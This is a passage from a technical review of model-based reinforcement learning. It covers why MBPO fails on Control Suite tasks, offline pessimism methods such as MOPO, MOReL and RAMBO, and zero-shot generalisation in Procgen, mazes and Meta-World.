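where y is the true next observation and reward, and ŷ is the prediction. On all six Gym tasks, the error settled well below 25%. On the failing hopper tasks it settled above 100%, which is worse than predicting zero for everything. On the other failing tasks it was above 25%. These errors were on the model's own training data, so even one-step rollouts were unreliable.

Next they replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, so that every imagined transition was correct. On six Control Suite tasks, this perfect model let MBPO improve where it had failed completely before. But on four of the six, MBPO still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC. Model errors therefore caused much of MBPO's poor performance, but something else also contributed.

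The critic's values were plainly wrong. They were near zero on some tasks and as low as −10⁸ on others, although rewards between 0 and 1 with γ = 0.99 can only add up to between 0 and 100. The underestimation was much milder with a perfect model. Layer normalisation, which limits the size of a network's outputs, also reduced it, but MBPO still didn't consistently beat SAC.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried several other fixes. Because neural networks can lose the ability to learn after long training, the researchers reset the model's parameters every 20,000 steps, but this made no difference. Resetting the actor and critic helped on the two tasks with the four-legged robot, where MBPO then beat SAC without resets by a wide margin. But resets also improved SAC, which then beat MBPO on most tasks. The researchers also tried 174 combinations of settings in 441 runs on hopper-stand and humanoid-stand.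 The best run briefly reached a return of 93 on hopper-stand before collapsing, while SAC averaged 300 after the same amount of experience.

### The same failure in ALM

ALM, which Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2022) describe in *Simplifying Model-based RL*, differs from MBPO in most respects. It compresses each observation into a vector and predicts the next vector. It trains the encoder, model and policy on a single objective, which combines predicted reward with a penalty for leading the agent where the model predicts badly. It builds on DDPG, which has a deterministic policy and explores by adding noise to its actions. ALM's imagined rollouts train only the policy, while the critic and reward predictor learn from real data.

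Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran ALM on the six highlighted tasks, with and without training the policy on imagined rollouts. ALM did well without the rollouts but didn't improve on a random policy with them. The version without rollouts still learned a model, which shaped its encoder, so the experiment isolates the harm from training on rollouts and isn't evidence against learning a model in itself.

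After these experiments, they concluded that the gap between the benchmarks was fundamental and that modern techniques could not close it. They didn't extend this conclusion to every agent that learns from imagined data, since DreamerV3 does very well in the Control Suite. They also wrote that imagined data hurt on all 15 tasks, which is hard to reconcile with their report that MBPO sometimes matched SAC.

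### Rewards that the model predicted too low

In the sequel, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil traced the problem to the form of the model's targets, which none of the 441 runs had changed. To study the model separately from the failing agent, they first trained SAC on Walker2d, a Gym task, and on humanoid-stand. They then fed the transitions from a successful SAC agent to MBPO's networks gradually, as if the agent were collecting them. The model now had plenty of examples of good behaviour, but on humanoid-stand it still predicted rewards near zero when the real ones were clearly positive.

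MBPO's networks predict the change in state and the reward together, and are trained on both with a single loss. If a joint's velocity changes by 10 in a step and the model is off by 10%, the squared error is 1. If the reward is 0.5 and the model predicts 0, the squared error is only 0.25, so the velocity has more influence on training. A humanoid has many such joints and only one reward. The variances that the networks learn could rebalance the loss, but here they evidently didn't.

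This mistake would barely raise the percentage error in the first paper. If the observation has length 20 and the reward is 1, predicting a reward of 0 adds only 5% error.

Underestimated rewards then lower the critic's values. Suppose a standing humanoid earns 0.8 per step. With γ = 0.99, and ignoring SAC's bonus for randomness, standing is worth 80. If the model predicts a reward of 0 and 95% of each batch is imagined, the average reward for standing is 0.04, and a critic that fits this average values standing at 4. Lying on the floor is worth 0 either way. The advantage of standing has shrunk from 80 to 4, and other errors in the critic can easily outweigh it.

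Training then gives the actor little incentive to stand up. Because the policy doesn't improve, the buffer fills with near-random behaviour, and the model has few high-reward examples to learn from. Even when the robot briefly stands, the true rewards make up a small part of each batch, and the model keeps producing false ones.

This chain can explain critics that predict almost no return. It is less convincing for values around −10⁸, because a predicted reward of −1 at every step would give a value of only −100. Those critics were probably also amplifying their own errors through the value estimates in their targets. The chain also doesn't fit the four-legged robot task, where the first paper found that imagined data made the critic's overestimates larger.

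### Harm without exploitation

The failure on humanoid-stand is close to the reverse of model exploitation. The good behaviour scored badly in the model, so the agent never adopted it. In the grid, the equivalent would be a robot whose model has every wall in the right place, and so no false shortcuts, but predicts a reward of 0 for entering C. The robot would then have no reason to go anywhere.

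Bhamidipaty and colleagues' definition of an exploitable model doesn't separate these cases. It leaves out errors in predicted rewards, and it counts a model that reverses the ranking of two policies as exploitable whether the model overrates the worse policy or underrates the better one. An experimenter can tell the cases apart by comparing predicted with real returns. An agent that exploits its model earns less than the model predicted, whereas a policy that stood up would earn more than this model predicts.

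The difference affects which remedy works, because an agent rarely tries actions it underrates and so rarely corrects the error. Making the agent more cautious about its model helps when the model predicts rewards that don't exist, but not when it fails to predict a real one.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested this with two descendants of MBPO that use the networks' uncertainty to decide which imagined data to keep. M2AC keeps the least uncertain half and lowers its rewards in proportion to the remaining uncertainty. MACURA, the method in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, discards data whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. On humanoid-stand, both failed with MBPO's original model and recovered once the model's targets were corrected, although neither method was tuned much. They probably failed because all seven networks share the same loss and so make the same mistake. If all seven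 predict no reward for standing, their predictions don't differ, and the measured uncertainty stays low despite the error.

### Two changes to the targets

The first correction rescales each target by subtracting its average in the buffer and dividing by its standard deviation. The agent reverses this calculation to turn the network's output into a prediction. Rewards and states now count about equally in the loss. The default guess also improves, because an output of 0 now stands for the target's average. If the average reward is 0.4, a network that outputs 0 predicts a reward of 0.4.

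On humanoid-stand, rescaling brought the error in predicted rewards close to zero, and the agent outperformed a random policy for the first time, though it still did worse than SAC. The second correction is to predict the next state directly instead of the change from the current one. Models commonly predict the change because most quantities change little from one step to the next. On humanoid-stand, however, the networks' predicted variance was much higher than on Walker2d, and direct prediction lowered it.

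It is less clear why this helps. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil argue that small errors in predicted changes can compound in unstable systems, but they used one-step rollouts, so errors could not compound within a rollout. The fall in variance may also be partly due to the units. A joint angle varies far more over an episode than within one step, so the same physical error looks smaller when divided by the larger spread.

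The effect on returns is better evidence. They tried all four combinations on the seven failing tasks, with three runs each:

| Model predicts | Targets not rescaled | Targets rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Change in state | Near random | Modest improvement, returns still low |
| Next state | Near random | Strong, stable returns on five of seven tasks |

In a larger comparison with six runs per task, MBPO with both changes beat SAC on the same five tasks, which were all the humanoid and four-legged robot tasks. It also kept MBPO's strong results on the six Gym tasks. The gap in the first paper was therefore not fundamental, at least for most of the failing tasks. The sequel treats the idea behind MBPO as sound and attributes the failures to details that happened to suit Gym.

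The corrected MBPO still fails on the two hopper tasks. One possible cause is a contact sensor, whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground. MBPO's networks predict a single bell curve for each reading, so if the force is equally likely to be 0 or 40, the best mean is 20, a force that never occurs. With the sensor removed, the corrected MBPO matched SAC on hopper-stand but not on hopper-hop. A better model of contact may not be enough, because in the first paper MBPO trailed SAC on the hopper even with a perfect model.

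ALM's failure is also unexplained. Its critic learns only from real rewards, so underestimated imagined rewards can't have lowered its value estimates the way they did in MBPO. They could still have distorted the policy, which learns from predicted rewards, but the sequel doesn't test ALM with corrected targets.

### A little imagined data on hard tasks

*MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) had already made imagined data work on some of the Control Suite's hardest tasks, with a humanoid and a dog. Its agent builds on TD3, a successor to DDPG, and replaces only 5% of each batch with one-step predictions. These are meant to correct the critic, whose targets depend on the value of the action the current policy would take next. The buffer often has no record of that action in that state.

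They checked this on a simulated dog learning to walk. They reset the simulator to recorded states, took the current policy's action and measured the critic's error on the true outcome. The error was clearly larger than on recorded actions held out from training. Adding 5% imagined data removed this difference, along with the overestimates that appeared early in training. As the number of updates per real step increased, performance on the dog tasks stayed flat or fell without imagined data, but improved or held steady with it.

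The benefit disappeared almost entirely when the model predicted the outcomes of random actions instead of the policy's own. Smaller models helped less, although even one with 64 units per layer was of some use.

Using 5% imagined data rather than 95% can't alone explain the success, since even a little imagined data had hurt MBPO badly on humanoid-stand. The model's design is a more likely explanation. It predicts the next state's code directly, keeps the size of that code within bounds, and has a separate loss term for the reward, which avoids both faults that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil later found in MBPO. In this agent, imagined data protects the actor from errors in the critic, whereas a purely model-free agent has to discover those errors by acting on them.

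## Keeping the policy where the model is reliable

A designer who can't make a model accurate everywhere can try to keep the policy away from situations where the model is wrong. This matters most in offline learning, because the agent can't test the model's false predictions. Most methods first estimate where the model is unreliable, but they differ in how they use the estimate.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

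An ensemble is a group of models trained to predict the same thing, such as MBPO's seven networks, whose predictions tend to differ where data is scarce. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, measure disagreement as the largest distance between any two predictions of the next state:

disc(s,a) = max ‖fᵢ(s,a) − fⱼ(s,a)‖

Disagreement between the models is meant to measure missing knowledge, not randomness in the environment. If a coin toss decides where the robot lands, well-trained models still predict the same average position.

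In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained an ensemble of models on data from a two-armed slot machine where only one arm had been pulled. The models' estimated uncertainty about the payout was about ten times as large for the untried arm as for the other.

Larger ensembles take more computation because every member needs training. On 12 sets of recordings from simulated robots, an agent that Ni and colleagues built scored 80.1 with 100 models, 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with five. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

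### A penalty for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every imagined reward:

r̃(s,a) = r̂(s,a) − λ u(s,a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the model's error, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

In the grid, suppose the robot plans with a network that wrongly predicts that "right" from B leads to C. Two other networks are used only to check its predictions. One also predicts C, but the other predicts that the robot stays at B, one cell away from C, so u = 1 for this move. All three networks agree on the recorded moves, so u = 0 for those. The route through the wall then has a return of 0.9 × (10 − λ), and the detour still has a return of 7.29. Without a penalty, the wall route has a return of 9, so the robot chooses it. With λ = 3, the wall route's return drops to 6.3 and the robot takes the detour.

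Suppose all three networks have learned that "right" always moves the robot one column over. They all predict C, so u = 0, and the route through the wall keeps its return of 9 however large λ is. A shared error like this is probably why the uncertainty-aware variants of MBPO failed on humanoid-stand.

If u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, no policy's penalised return can exceed its real return. However, the λ used in this proof is very cautious. If γ = 0.99, rewards are at most 1 and u measures total variation distance, λ is 99, so a 1% error cancels almost a full reward. Yu and colleagues therefore tune λ by hand. They also have no u that is guaranteed to bound the error, so they use the largest standard deviation that any network predicts for its own output. Unlike disagreement between networks, this also penalises moves whose outcomes are random.

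MBPO adds a model to SAC, and MOPO adds a penalty to MBPO, so the three methods are closely matched. These scores are averages calculated from their results on 12 offline datasets. BRAC-v is a model-free method designed for offline learning that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| SAC | 4.1 |
| MBPO | 23.5 |
| MOPO | 36.7 |
| BRAC-v | 30.0 |

MOPO's gain over SAC comes more from the model than from the penalty. The penalty helped on 11 of the 12 datasets, but on the remaining one it cut the score from 56.0 to 23.7. BRAC-v beat MOPO on all three datasets recorded from a single half-trained policy, which contain little variety for a model to learn from.

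### Halting in unknown territory

MOReL replaces the penalty with a state called HALT. The model sends the agent there whenever disagreement exceeds a threshold, and the agent then can't leave and gets a negative reward at every step. A MOPO agent may take an uncertain step if later rewards make up for the penalty, but a MOReL agent can't reach those rewards once it enters HALT.

Kidambi and colleagues compared MOReL with the same agent without HALT on four simulated robots. Without HALT, the agent did about as well as early model-free offline methods, but on three of the robots its performance could fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates. MOReL's performance stayed stable, and its return in the pessimistic model never rose much above its real return.

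MOReL's guarantee weakens the sooner the best policy in the real environment would reach situations the data doesn't cover well. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no offline algorithm can do much better. Performance therefore depends heavily on the data. On the four-legged Ant, MOReL scored 3,663 with data from a half-trained policy and 1,001 with data from random behaviour.

A simpler version ends the rollout and counts all later rewards as zero. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to a HALT state with a reward of zero. This deters the agent only if it would otherwise expect positive rewards. In a task that penalizes the robot for every move, a zero-reward stop is attractive, so the policy could learn to seek out uncertainty.

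### Stopping when uncertainty accumulates

A rollout can also go wrong through many small errors, none of which crosses a threshold. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) therefore stop a rollout if one prediction is too uncertain or if the total uncertainty along the rollout exceeds a budget. With a budget of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.05 per step, a rollout would stop after 20 steps.

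The method treats the ensemble's predictions like readings from several imperfect sensors and combines them into one estimate. This removes much of the false randomness that arises when an agent picks a different network at each step. The method assumes that the networks have enough capacity and that their errors have no common bias within the trusted region, so it doesn't protect against the shared error in the grid.

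The same research group used this method to train a small balancing robot, the Mini Wheelbot, to race. After 11 minutes of real experience, it substantially outperformed a conventional predictive controller. That controller was not a model-free learner, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of learning a model. In another application, a second policy replaces any action that the model predicts will lead to failure or to a region where its predictions are uncertain. This reduced failures during training about a hundredfold compared with methods that only limit the expected number of failures.

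*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds two uses of disagreement to DreamerV3. Five small networks predict the code of the next image, and the agent earns a bonus for reaching states where they disagree, so that it collects data there. A filter also removes unreliable rollouts before the policy learns from them. It flags a state if its uncertainty is more than two standard deviations above the recent average for that step of imagination, and discards any rollout with at least a quarter of its states flagged.

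On a simulated highway, the new agent earned an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3 and 208 for the best model-free agent tested. The bonus and the filter each helped on their own. The new agent's crash intensity was higher than DreamerV3's, at 3,064 against 2,449, but it drove further, and crash intensity per metre was similar. On six robot tasks, chosen because DreamerV3 learned them much better from direct state readings than from images, the average score rose from 457 to 608.

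The filter compares each rollout with recent ones, so if most rollouts become unreliable together, the average rises and the filter removes few of them. The bonus, like the one in Oren and colleagues' tree search, suits only an agent that can still gather data.

### What the penalties were fixing

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether offline methods gain from avoiding model errors by removing the errors. They replaced the learned model with the true simulator and changed nothing else. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every uncertainty penalty becomes zero. If model errors had been the only problem, scores should have held steady or improved. With MOBILE, the strongest penalty method at the time, several of them collapsed instead:

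| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

The short rollouts caused this. Suppose every rollout in the grid starts at A and lasts one step. The robot can reach D but never acts from there, so no update corrects the value of D. If the critic's initial estimate for D is 20, the value of "down" from A becomes 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the policy moves the robot to D. Sims and colleagues call states like D edge-of-reach states. In a simple test environment, correcting the values of only 0.4% of states solved the problem.

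The critic's values on the robot tasks were also evidence for this cause. False rewards could have produced those values only if the model had predicted rewards of around 10⁸, but the predicted rewards stayed below 10. Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the recorded data, where the models' predictions differ, so a penalty meant for model errors also lowers the inflated values there.

RAVL, the alternative from Sims and colleagues, leaves the model's rewards unchanged and trains several critics, using their lowest estimate as the target. Its average score over 12 datasets with a learned model is 77.3, close to MOBILE's 80.0. On these benchmarks, most of the benefit of a penalty seems to come from handling the states where rollouts end. Sims and colleagues caution that learned models are already very accurate on these tasks. Where models are less accurate, an agent may need both a penalty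 and multiple critics.

### Training against a worst-case model

*RAMBO-RL* (2022) needs no estimate of uncertainty. It trains the policy against a model that changes to make the policy fail, while still fitting the recorded data. The objective is

max over π of [ min over m in M of J(π, m) ]

where M is the set of models that agree closely enough with the data and J(π, m) is the return of policy π in model m.

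The robot's recordings contain no attempt to move right from B, so a model in which this move fails fits them perfectly. In that model the route through the wall returns 0, so the robot takes the detour. In principle this works even if every network in an ensemble predicts C, because the method searches for a bad outcome and doesn't depend on the networks disagreeing. But the adversary searches by adjusting a neural network, and it may not find that outcome.

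The method has to keep training the model alongside the policy, and its results depend on how far the model may change. Too little freedom leaves some errors open to exploitation, while too much makes every untried move look disastrous. In the results that Ni and colleagues compiled for 12 robot datasets, RAMBO averages 68.9 and MOPO 70.3, so the worst-case approach has no clear advantage there. (MOPO's scores in this compilation are higher than in its original paper.)

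### The price of caution

All these forms of pessimism can also keep an agent from good behaviour that its data doesn't cover. If there were no wall between B and C, a robot that avoided the untried move would get 7.29 instead of 9.

Suppose instead that the robot tries the move once and takes the detour if the move fails. It then gets 9 if the way is open and 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56 if it isn't. Trying is better on average if the chance that the way is open is above about 30%. A worst-case agent never tries while a wall is consistent with its data, even if the way is 90% likely to be open.

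Ni and colleagues built an agent, NEUBAY, on this reasoning. For each imagined rollout, it picks one of its 100 models at random and uses it throughout. The policy has a memory and learns to do well on average across the models, so it can try a move whose outcome is uncertain and adjust to the result. NEUBAY has no penalty and stops a rollout only when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data.

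Rollouts in Ni and colleagues' method often run for 64 to 512 steps, and shorter ones did much worse. When they lowered the stopping threshold to the 90th percentile of uncertainty in the data, the average score on the 12 robot datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The critic greatly overestimated values, which is consistent with the edge-of-reach explanation. With γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate at the end of a rollout has a weight of 0.95 after five steps but only 0.05 after 300. A safe horizon calculated from a model's worst error is of little use for judging these rollouts, because they continue only where the models agree.

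Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY barely changed its average score on the 12 datasets, while the largest penalty lowered it to 57.4. Heavy penalties significantly harmed performance on six of eight datasets of poor behaviour, where the agent most needs to depart from what it has seen. But on one Hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY was also weaker overall on narrow datasets, and was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets of fairly good but repetitive behaviour.

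These scores may overstate how well NEUBAY works as an offline method. Like many researchers in this field, Ni and colleagues tuned some settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which a true offline learner could not do.

### Repairing the model from preferences

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes correcting the model without collecting new experience. People can often see that an imagined event is impossible even if they couldn't perform the task themselves. RENEW is designed to have a person choose the more realistic of two imagined transitions. The person isn't asked which is better for the task, because they might then prefer an impossible transition in which the robot reaches the goal by passing through a wall.

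For a single pair of transitions, to which the model assigns probabilities p and p′, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

p / (p + p′)

If the model gives "right" from B a 90% chance of reaching C and a 10% chance of staying at B, the predicted chance that the person will choose "stays at B" is only 10%. When the person does choose it, training shifts probability from C to B. In RENEW, more of the questions are about states where an ensemble's predictions differ.

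Bhamidipaty and colleagues pretrained models of small mazes and then gave each 1,600 such judgements. The table shows the percentage of transitions predicted correctly.

| Maze size | Before | Questions spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

The judgements came from a program that knew the true transitions, so they did not include the mistakes real people make. Preferences also carry little information, and a model trained from scratch needed about a million judgements to match the accuracy it could get from 1,000 recorded transitions. Ensembles tend to miss errors that all their networks share, so RENEW requests few judgements about them.

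The main experiments measure prediction error and uncertainty but not the return of a policy trained in the repaired model, so they don't directly show that exploitation decreased. Even a model that predicts 97% of transitions correctly can be wrong about a wall that affects the policy's return.

### Better predictions, worse decisions

Some agents learn better policies from less accurate models. In *PWM*, Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues (2025) study agents that improve their policy by following gradients through the model, as the original Dreamer did. In their simplest example, the agent chooses the angle at which to throw a ball over a wall. If the ball hits the wall, it sticks, so a small change of angle does not change how far it travels, and the gradient gives no direction for improvement.

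They compared three versions of the problem. The shortfall is the gap between the best possible result and the one the optimiser found.

| Model | Prediction error | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| True physics | 0 | 16.85 |
| More accurate network | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| Smoother network | 1.13 | 3.47 |

The smoother network blurred the sudden change at the wall into a slope that the optimiser could follow. On the simulated Ant, too, smoother models had higher prediction errors but led to better final policies, although policies improved faster at first with less smooth models. This advantage applies to agents that use the model's gradients, and DreamerV3's actor does not use them.

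A planner can also fail because it scores correct predictions badly. Many recent planners represent the goal as a compressed image and choose plans whose predicted final state is closest to it. In the grid, a robot at B is one cell from C, and moving down takes it further away. A planner that looks one move ahead and scores straight-line distance will stay at B, even if its model places the wall correctly. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) reports this failure in a learned model. The planner stopped near a wall when it scored plans by distance in the compressed space, but went through the doorway when it used a score based on reachability.

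*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, ICML 2026) identifies another scoring error. The planner predicts a long sequence of actions but carries out only the first few before it replans. It had been scoring the state at the end of the full sequence, which it never directly reached. Scoring the state at the replanning point instead fixed the problem on two standard tasks. It didn't solve a harder navigation task with a distant door, where planning with the best single score succeeded in only 26.5% of attempts. Giving the planner intermediate waypoints and a local controller raised success to between 78.8% and 92.7%.

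An agent can also perform well when its score is poor at ranking plans. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, carried out the plans that two released agents had considered, including the rejected ones. Planning in a simple maze succeeded in 91% of episodes, yet the plan with the best score at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than one picked at random from the remaining candidates. A wide search and frequent replanning had helped to make up for the poor ranking.

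## Performance in changed environments without further learning

A zero-shot test changes the environment after training and does not let the agent learn from the change. In the grid, the designer could move the wall (a new layout), move the goal (a new task), put a coloured filter over the camera (a disturbed observation) or wax the floor so that a move sometimes carries the robot two cells (altered physics). A dynamics model affects performance differently in each case, and an agent that handles a new layout well may still fail on a slippery floor.

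### Why a model might generalise better than a value function

When the wall moves, a table of transitions goes out of date just as a table of Q-values does. But if the camera shows the walls and the robot has trained in many different grids, a neural network can learn the general rule that a wall blocks any move into it. A planner can then apply this rule in a new grid. A value network trained on the same images could also learn to recognise good moves in new grids directly, so it is unclear why the model should generalise any better.

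*The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) proves that, given the same recorded transitions, a model-based agent rules out at least as many candidate value functions as a model-free agent, and sometimes more. The theorem assumes that transitions are deterministic, the reward is known, and the agent has a list of environments it might be in. The model-based agent rules out every environment that contradicts the transitions and keeps the optimal value functions of the rest. The model-free agent starts with the optimal value function of each environment and rules out those that violate the Bellman equation on the same transitions.

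Suppose the robot's controls in the grid are either normal or have "right" and "down" swapped. The robot can make the same moves either way, so each cell has the same value in both cases. The robot presses "right" in A and arrives in B. With swapped controls it would have arrived in D, so a model-based agent knows that the controls are normal and that "right" is the best button to press in E. But B and D are both worth 8.1. The value function for swapped controls gives "right" in A a value of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, and the recorded move to B gives the same value. This value function therefore passes the Bellman test, and the model-free agent still can't tell whether to press "right" or "down" in E.

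The advantage disappears if the list includes every possible transition table, because observing one transition then gives no information about any other. A model helps only if it can learn some regularity in the world.

Young and colleagues then tested whether ordinary neural networks learn such regularities, using 3 × 3 grids in which the agent could see the walls. Every agent received all possible transitions from one-wall grids, plus a varying amount of data from two-wall grids. One agent trained a value network on the recorded data. The others trained the same kind of network on rollouts from a learned model, using the same number of transitions per update. An agent failed if there was any cell in a two-wall grid where it chose the wrong move in most of its 30 training runs.

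| Recorded moves in two-wall grids | Recorded data only | One-step rollouts | Ten-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All moves | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moves along the path to the goal | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moves from the cell furthest from the goal | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If the data cover only the path to the goal, the model can predict the outcomes of the other moves, but if they cover only a single cell, finding the path requires longer rollouts.

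The bottom row corresponds to a zero-shot test. The rollouts start from recorded states, so an agent with no data from two-wall grids never practises in them, even if its model would predict them well. Dreamer's policy is in much the same position when it enters a new layout. An agent that plans when it acts could run its model from the new state, which Young and colleagues expect would help but did not test.

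They also compared the two approaches in agents that kept learning as they acted. In random mazes and a button-pressing puzzle, where the same rules hold everywhere, agents with a suitable learned model beat agents that replayed past data once the task was complex enough. In an open grid where each cell was identified only by an arbitrary label, there was nothing to generalise, and agents with a model did worse than those using replay as the grid grew.

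In another puzzle, some learned models outperformed a perfect one. The agent earned a reward only when the ends of several pipes were active at once, but the learned models predicted some reward when most of the ends were active. This false prediction guided the agent towards the real reward. A model-based agent's advantage can therefore come from a helpful error rather than better knowledge of the environment.

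### New levels in sixteen video games

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) reports a closely matched comparison on a much larger scale, using Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game for 30 million frames, then played levels they had never seen. Scores are averages over the games, rescaled so that 1 is the highest possible.

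| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Q-learner with a model | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Q-learner with a model and image reconstruction | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The Q-learner shares MuZero's code, network architecture and replay method, but it learns by Q-learning and acts without search. The second agent also learns to predict rewards and values five steps ahead. It never uses these predictions to choose a move, so its gain of 0.09 on new levels comes from how model learning changes the network's internal representation.

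Adding MuZero's tree search raises the score by 0.12 on the training levels but by less than half as much, 0.05, on new levels.

The remaining agents have an extra self-supervised loss, which trains the network to predict something other than reward. In self-prediction, the network predicts its own later encodings of the game. The contrastive loss trains it to pick out the true future encoding from a set of wrong ones. These two losses add 0.13 to 0.14 to MuZero's score on new levels, and image reconstruction adds 0.07.

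The best agent scores 0.28 more than the plain Q-learner. Half of that gain comes from self-supervision, about a third from learning a model and less than a fifth from search. Adding the parts in a different order changes the split, but doesn't seem to make search more important. Search adds only 0.03 when the agents with and without it both reconstruct images. The Q-learner with a model and reconstruction scores higher than plain MuZero, although their ranges over training runs overlap. Most of the advantage of a model on these games therefore comes from representation learning.

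MuZero's advantage over the Q-learner on new levels also mostly reflects greater skill at the games. The Q-learner keeps 71% of its training score when the levels change, and MuZero keeps 69%. With self-prediction or the contrastive loss, MuZero keeps 81%, so these losses seem to help it generalize.

The variety of the training data matters more than any of these differences. With the number of frames held constant, plain MuZero scored 0.07 on new levels after training on 10 levels, 0.29 after 100, 0.50 after 500 and 0.68 with an unlimited supply. Some of these figures come from a single training run, but the increase is very large. With only 10 levels, the best self-supervised agent scored just 0.13. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that also training model-free agents to predict the next state and reward made them generalise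 worse on two simulated robot tasks when there were few training variations.

Model-free agents can also do well on new levels. One designed for this kind of test scored 0.485, nearly as much as MuZero, but it trained on 200 million frames per game, compared with MuZero's 30 million.

Some individual results were much worse than the averages. In Maze, MuZero scored 0.58 on training levels and −0.25 on new ones, and none of the seven agents scored above −0.19 on the new levels. A negative score is below the baseline, which is set at 0. Search can also hurt performance. In Fruitbot, MuZero scored 0.31 on new levels, while the plain Q-learner scored 0.69. Anand and colleagues attribute such cases to errors that accumulate when MuZero searches in a poor model, since reconstruction raised its Fruitbot score to 0.57.

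However, better images did not always raise the score. In Chaser, plain MuZero's model lost the player's position within five steps. Reconstruction fixed this but left the score at 0.24, while the contrastive loss raised it to 0.89.

### New mazes and scarce data

Planning worked much better in the mazes of *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The agent controls a moving point and must reach a goal given as an image. It learns a dynamics model from recordings of random movement, without rewards. To act, it searches for a sequence of moves that brings the predicted encoding close to the goal's, and it replans after every step.

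They compared this planner with five model-free methods that learn from the same recordings. All six solved a single fixed maze every time. After training on between 5 and 40 mazes, only the planner reliably solved new ones, and five training mazes were enough. The model-free methods got worse as the new mazes became less like the training mazes.

MuZero failed in Procgen's Maze while this planner succeeded, probably in part because MuZero's search depends on a policy prior and a value network, which may not recognise good moves in a new maze. Those networks also held back search in the new Pac-Man mazes that Hamrick and colleagues used. Sobal and colleagues' planner has neither network, and the designer gives it the goal directly. Its training data also came from random movement, so it wasn't concentrated on the routes of a trained agent. I infer that these differences matter from how the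 agents work, but no experiment has separated their effects.

Sobal and colleagues varied the quality and quantity of the recordings in a simpler environment with two rooms joined by a door. With 3 million transitions of good data, the planner did worse than the model-free methods, reaching the goal in 79.6% of attempts compared with their 86% to 100%. The researchers suggest that the planner gains less from skilful trajectories because it learns only how the world responds to actions, not which actions to take. With a few thousand transitions, the planner was the best of the six methods and succeeded almost half the time.

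In another test, no recorded trajectory passed through the door, so an agent had to combine what it had learned in each room. The planner's success rate fell to 34.4%, and four of the model-free methods did worse. The fifth, HILP, succeeded every time. HILP has no dynamics model, but it learns an encoding in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them. A well-organised representation helped more than planning in this test, although HILP failed in the new mazes.

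These results come from three training runs per method in simple navigation tasks. The planner also differs from the other methods in its encoder and training losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning as well as the Procgen experiments do. Planning made testing about 100 times slower.

### New tasks

A correct dynamics model remains correct when the goal moves, but the agent has to find out the new reward to benefit from the model.

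Sobal and colleagues gave their agent this information. They reversed the sign of the objective in the planner trained to reach goals, so that it moved away from a second agent, which chased it along the shortest path. HILP can make a similar switch by reversing its direction of movement through its encoding. Without further training, the planner escaped more often than HILP and kept a greater distance from the chaser. The other four methods can only move towards a goal, so they could not be tested on this task.

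Anand and colleagues trained agents on either 10 or 45 tasks from Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agents had to work out what the task was from camera images and their recent rewards, which offer some clues about an unfamiliar task. The table shows success rates.

| Training tasks | Tested on | Q-learner | MuZero | MuZero with image reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
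| 10 | Training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| 10 | New tasks | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| 45 | Training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| 45 | New tasks | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |

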